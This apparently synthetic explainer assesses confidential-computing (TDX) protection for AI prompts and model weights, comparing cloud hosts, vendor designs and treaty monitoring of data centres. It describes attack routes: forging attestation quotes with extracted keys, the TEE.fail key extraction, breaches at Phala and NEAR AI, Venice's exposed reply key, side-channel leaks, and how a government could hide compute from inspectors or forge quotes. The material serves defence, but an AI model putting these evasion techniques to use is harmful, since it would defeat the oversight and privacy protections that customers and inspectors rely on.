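### A large cloud, a small host and an anonymous machine

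The same TDX server gives very different protection depending on who has the key to the room.

| | Large cloud | Small host | Anonymous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the server | Staff who pass guards and biometric checks | The host's staff, and perhaps the owner of the building | The machine's owner, at any time |
| Evidence of location | Google's registry, or Azure's certificates for its virtual TPMs | An endorsement, if the host issues one | None that would help |
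| What discourages an attack | Reputation, contracts and many possible witnesses | Contracts and a smaller reputation | Very little |
| Main remaining worry | A dishonest insider or a government order | Weak physical security that the customer cannot see | The owner |

A large cloud is the best of these for the clinic. Google's data centres have armed guards, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. The clinic's policy should also require the processor to appear in the registry of the operator that the AI company named. The AI company should put the same rule in its key service, where it would stop a forged quote from releasing the weights.

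Small hosts are harder to judge. OVH and OpenMetal, for example, rent out whole TDX servers and let customers install their own software, which solves the problem of closed-source firmware. But without an endorsement, the clinic can't tell from a quote whether the server is in the host's data center or someone's garage. An endorsement shows only that the host claims the machine as its own. The clinic would still need an audit, or at least a convincing description, of how the host controls access. An AI company may have to choose between a large cloud with stronger safeguards and a small host with more open software. For patient notes, I would not consider the small host better merely because more of its software can be inspected.

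Using several hosts does not reduce the risk of a leak. If three operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer, but any of the three could leak the notes.

An anonymous machine offers the clinic almost no protection against its owner. For example, an owner on Manifold Labs' service who had extracted the server's attestation key could forge the quote that unlocks the encrypted disk. An allow-list would not prevent this, because the owner of an approved machine can attack it at leisure. These machines may be good value for work that contains no secrets, but the clinic should not send them patient notes, and the AI company should not send them its weights.

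## What AI services built this way ask their users to trust

Two AI services running on identical TDX servers in the same guarded building can give the clinic very different protection, depending on what each service encrypts, where it decrypts that data, and who can inspect its code.

### Protecting notes and protecting weights

The clinic's notes and the AI company's weights take different routes through a service, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the notes and protecting the weights as independent goals. Suppose the AI company decrypts its weights only inside a trust domain but ends the clinic's encrypted connection at an ordinary gateway in front of that domain. The operator can read every note at the gateway, but it cannot read the weights.

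Prompts usually pass through more places than model weights do. A service may keep recent prompts in a cache, or search a database of patient records for background to add to them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a short account of the company's research, describes two servers that have to read a customer's prompt. One handles the request and converts the text into tokens, and the other runs the model. Only the server that runs the model receives the weights, so protecting only that server would secure the weights but leave prompts readable on the other.

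### The reference design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a confidential inference system into three components:

- The inference service decrypts prompts and weights inside a TEE and runs the model there. Ordinary programs on the same server start the TEE and carry its encrypted traffic through one fixed channel.
- The provisioning procedure encrypts the finished weights and gives the key to a key service.
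- The build environment turns source code into the program that runs in the TEE.

Anthropic was exploring a design in which most of the inference server stays outside the TEE, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. Inside the TEE, a small loader decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chips. The loader is general-purpose, so it rarely has to change. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed them.

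In that version, the hypervisor isolates the loader, because the methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. Anthropic would therefore rely on its compute providers for the hypervisor and physical security. A TDX service with a confidential GPU requires less trust in the operator. Anthropic described the work as early research and did not promise a product.

The reference design also separates systemic risks from introduced risks. Systemic risks come with the components that the AI company buys or rents, such as a flaw in the TDX module or a break in a standard encryption method. The company can do little about these except watch for announcements and install fixes quickly. Introduced risks come from the company's own code, design and settings. For example, the company might release its weights key to a machine with debug on, a mistake that a security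 review could find.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports two incidents in November 2026 that came from introduced risks. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed its protection. At NEAR AI, another provider, an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside the TEE to run malicious code there.

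The hardware worked correctly at NEAR AI, and it would probably have stopped the attack at Phala if the company had used it properly. A company that reviews NEAR AI's software had noticed part of the problem in August but missed the steps the attacker later used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services. Two incidents are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, but customers of a small provider should examine its settings at least as closely as its choice of chip.

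### RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5

How well the AI company has to protect its weights depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities and should withstand thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable states.

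According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels where it is available, and sets three conditions. The table compares these conditions with the TDX service in the example.

| RAND's condition | The AI company's TDX service |
|---|---|
| The TEE includes protection against physical attacks | Falls short, since TEE.fail extracted keys with cheap equipment |
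| A TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and keeps it | Falls short if the key service runs on an ordinary machine |
| The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed, and does not leak the weights | Achievable, with a published build and a careful review |

Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so restarting one could erase the key it holds. The company could keep one protected machine running at all times and hold the key in its encrypted memory. For an especially risky model, the company could also disconnect the key service from the network except when a server needs to load the weights.

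At these levels, the model's owner may also have to give up its own access to the unencrypted weights. It could train the model inside a TEE, or encrypt the weights and then destroy every unencrypted copy. For SL5, RAND also recommends having a team of experts search for undiscovered flaws in the components that protect the weights.

A model that summarises patient notes probably doesn't need SL4. A laboratory with a far more dangerous model could not rely on TDX alone, because the processor does not meet the physical condition. The laboratory would also have to control access to the building, so its security would depend on the people who control that access.

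### Cohere, NVIDIA and Meta compared

Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted to businesses that don't want Cohere or its cloud provider to read their prompts. NVIDIA's reference architecture lets a company install a proprietary model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model process their messages without Meta or WhatsApp reading them.

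| | Cohere | NVIDIA | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs | Any suitable confidential virtual machine, with NVIDIA GPUs | AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs |
| Who checks the evidence | Intel Trust Authority, whose result the customer's software checks | A key-release authority | The WhatsApp app |
| Public code | The build process, container policy and, according to Cohere, the container images | None required | Some, but not fully reproducible |
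| Who holds the keys | The TEE generates the keys that protect requests | The key-release authority holds the key to the weights | The app and the TEE agree on keys for each session |
| What the user still trusts | The chip makers, Intel's verifier and some closed firmware | The model owner's software, the application and the key-release administrators | The chip makers, Meta's build process and the relay operator |

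**Cohere.** The customer's software encrypts each request directly to the TEE, so Cohere's load balancers carry only encrypted text. Cohere describes the container images as open source. But when the product launched in September 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving stack. The clinic should therefore confirm that it can get the source code for the exact release it connects to.

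Cohere also plays down physical attacks. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* says that data outside the processor is always encrypted, so someone who copies the memory learns nothing useful. It lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as probing the chip, as a remaining risk. The TEE.fail attack worked on encrypted data without probing the chip.

In NVIDIA's architecture, the model's owner supplies the entire guest image, the software that runs in the protected machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the architecture does not protect against a malicious guest image or an application that logs prompts. It suggests that the parties can agree on signed software, permitted network routes and logging rules instead of reading each other's source code, though sensitive deployments may still require a source review.

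This is less strict than the audit by every party that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for, but it is reasonable if the clinic controls the network around the machine, because the clinic can then block outside connections so the program cannot send the notes anywhere. If the AI company controls the network, a source review is the better safeguard.

**Meta.** WhatsApp sends requests by Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that passes them through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the user's network address but not the message, and Meta's server receives the message without the address. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design and found several weaknesses:

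- The server could give each user a different encryption key and recognise the user by it later.
- Attestation reports contained no nonce, so someone who physically extracted a server's private key could have kept using it with an old report. Meta has since fixed this.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the software to check it. Trail of Bits rated this as highly severe, since changing a single instruction could add a backdoor.

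Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the review also found gaps in what the measurements covered, and that measurements should include environment variables and startup options.

Apple and Google have built private AI clouds on their own chips. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Apple takes X-ray and optical images of the servers' circuit boards during manufacture and compares them with reference images to detect tampering, a physical risk that Intel leaves to the operator. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 and runs its models on Google's TPU chips. Google released a summary of an outside audit but no source code at launch.

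Meta's, Apple's and Google's systems do not use TDX, so their records are evidence about the general approach, not Intel's product. Apple and Google also design the chips that run their models, so no separate chip maker vouches for their servers as Intel does for a TDX server.

Apple tries to prevent an attacker from choosing whose requests reach a compromised machine, so that someone who breaks into one server sees only the requests that happen to arrive there. Cohere gives each customer dedicated servers, which prevents leaks between customers but lets an attacker know which machines to target. For the clinic, a dedicated server is probably still better if the operator guards it well.

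*OpenPcc (2026)* presents an open-source design that does use TDX. The prototype combines evidence from a TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100, and keeps verifiable software logs. Its tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it is not yet close to a commercial service.

### Launches by frontier laboratories

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. The service is in alpha and has no date for general release. OpenAI has apparently not named the processor, so the service should not count as a TDX deployment yet.

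A frontier laboratory also has to detect misuse, which is difficult if its staff cannot read prompts. Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced an alternative that protects stored data, but not data in use, by keeping it in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* ("OpenAI Tests Private Inference", 2026).

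OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which automated software looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage to which only the customer has the keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text behind it. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

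In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. This is plausible if customers can check what the safety software looks for and what it reports. OpenAI's August description of Private Safety Processing does not mention attestation, so a customer with only that description would have to take both on trust.

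### What the clinic must still believe

Suppose the AI company offers the clinic two versions of its service. One is hosted and follows Cohere's pattern. The other follows NVIDIA's architecture and runs the model on a server that the clinic rents, with network connections that the clinic controls. The table lists what the clinic has to take on trust in each case, even if every check succeeds.

| | Hosted service | Server rented by the clinic |
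|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processor maker and NVIDIA built the isolation correctly and guard their root keys | The same |
| Building | Nobody has tampered with the server or used a stolen key to imitate it | The same |
| Verification | Intel Trust Authority judges the evidence honestly | The key-release authority accepts only the agreed software |
| Model server | Reviewers of the public code have not missed any logging or serious flaw | The AI company's private software doesn't leak notes, or the network rules stop it |
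| Application | The clinic's own software encrypts correctly and stops if a check fails | The application in front of the model does not record notes |

The AI company's software on the rented server has to contact the key service to get the key to the model weights, and a malicious program could later use that connection to send out the clinic's notes. The clinic could allow the connection only at startup and close it before the first note arrives.

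The hosted service is the better choice for a clinic with few technical staff, as long as the code is public and somebody competent has read it. The rented server makes more sense if the AI company refuses to publish its code, but the clinic would need someone who can manage the network rules.

### Leaks that attestation does not prevent

Code that the clinic has approved can still send out information. Logging is the obvious example, but a safety system can also reveal something about the notes. Suppose an alert has 16 possible categories and four levels of severity. That gives

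16 × 4 = 64 possible alerts, or 6 bits

Six bits are too few to hold a patient note, but they can still reveal something about it. If the AI company changed the rules so that one category covered notes mentioning HIV, each alert in that category would reveal a diagnosis. The clinic should therefore ask for the detection rules to be part of the measured software, and for a public record of every change.

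Traffic patterns can also leak information. Encryption hides a message's content but not its approximate length, and many services send a reply a few letters at a time, as the model writes it. If each word travels separately, an observer can distinguish "benign" from "malignant" because the encrypted message for the latter is three bytes longer. The AI company can prevent this by padding all messages to the same length or by sending the whole summary at once. Even then, the number of requests may reveal how many patients the clinic saw that day. Cohere lists timing, message sizes and the choice of model among its remaining risks.

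Response times can reveal what other customers wrote. A server that caches intermediate results from earlier prompts answers faster when a new prompt starts with the same text. If customers share a cache, one could guess the start of another's prompt, submit it and see whether the reply comes unusually quickly. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this.

The model's outputs can leak secrets outside the protected boundary. If the AI company trained its model on another hospital's records, the model might repeat parts of them in a summary.

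Replies also need protection. In November 2026, a researcher reported a flaw in the encrypted service of Venice, which resells private inference. The customer's request included the key for encrypting the reply, but that key was sent outside the encrypted part. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could substitute their own key and read the reply. The researcher also warned that an instruction to repeat the conversation could expose everything the customer had written. The flaw shows how much privacy can depend on details outside the TEE. Four earlier reviews, including one by Miller, had missed it.

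### Monitoring AI for governments

Governments might want to check that a data centre follows rules on AI without reading its users' conversations. In a proposal written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Gloria Z suggests building such checks on the attestation that private AI services already provide.

The data centre would run software that passes every prompt through safety checks, enforces access rules and records how much computing power each job uses. An inspector could review the source code, then request a fresh quote to confirm that the data centre was running that software. Neither step requires access to users' prompts. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance.

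An international agreement would also need a complete account of the data centre's work. A quote describes one virtual machine, but the hypervisor can start another one that runs something else. Gloria Z illustrates the problem with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the owner hides 1% of this capacity, the hidden work amounts to

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

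At that rate, the owner would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days (10⁷ seconds). Real training runs more slowly than a chip's maximum speed, so it would take longer, but probably still less than a year.

Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring the building's electricity use and network traffic. They could also repeat a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, or have a GPU run a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to hold. A GPU that had other data in its memory could not finish in time. Detailed counters on the chips would reveal more, but researchers have shown that they can leak users' secrets.

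Physical security is much harder to achieve under a treaty than in the clinic's case. The clinic relies on the cloud company's guards to keep attackers away from the server, but under a treaty the guards may work for the government that the inspectors suspect of cheating. That government could extract keys from its own servers and use them to forge attestation quotes, and a registry of approved machines would not stop it.

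A government might also pressure a chip maker in its own country to certify false evidence, so other countries would be unlikely to accept a system that relied only on American manufacturers. Gloria Z considers trust in the chip makers the biggest unresolved problem and recommends open hardware designs that outsiders can inspect, such as the OpenTitan security chip. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the factory had followed the design.

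Gloria Z remains fairly optimistic because companies already have commercial reasons to make their services easier to verify. This argument is convincing for software, since reproducible builds and public logs benefit both customers and inspectors, but much less so for physical security. As Gloria Z partly concedes, a company whose customers trust its guards has little reason to pay for chips that can resist tampering by its own staff. Governments would probably have to fund those chips, and until they exist, inspectors would need seals, cameras and regular visits to the machines.
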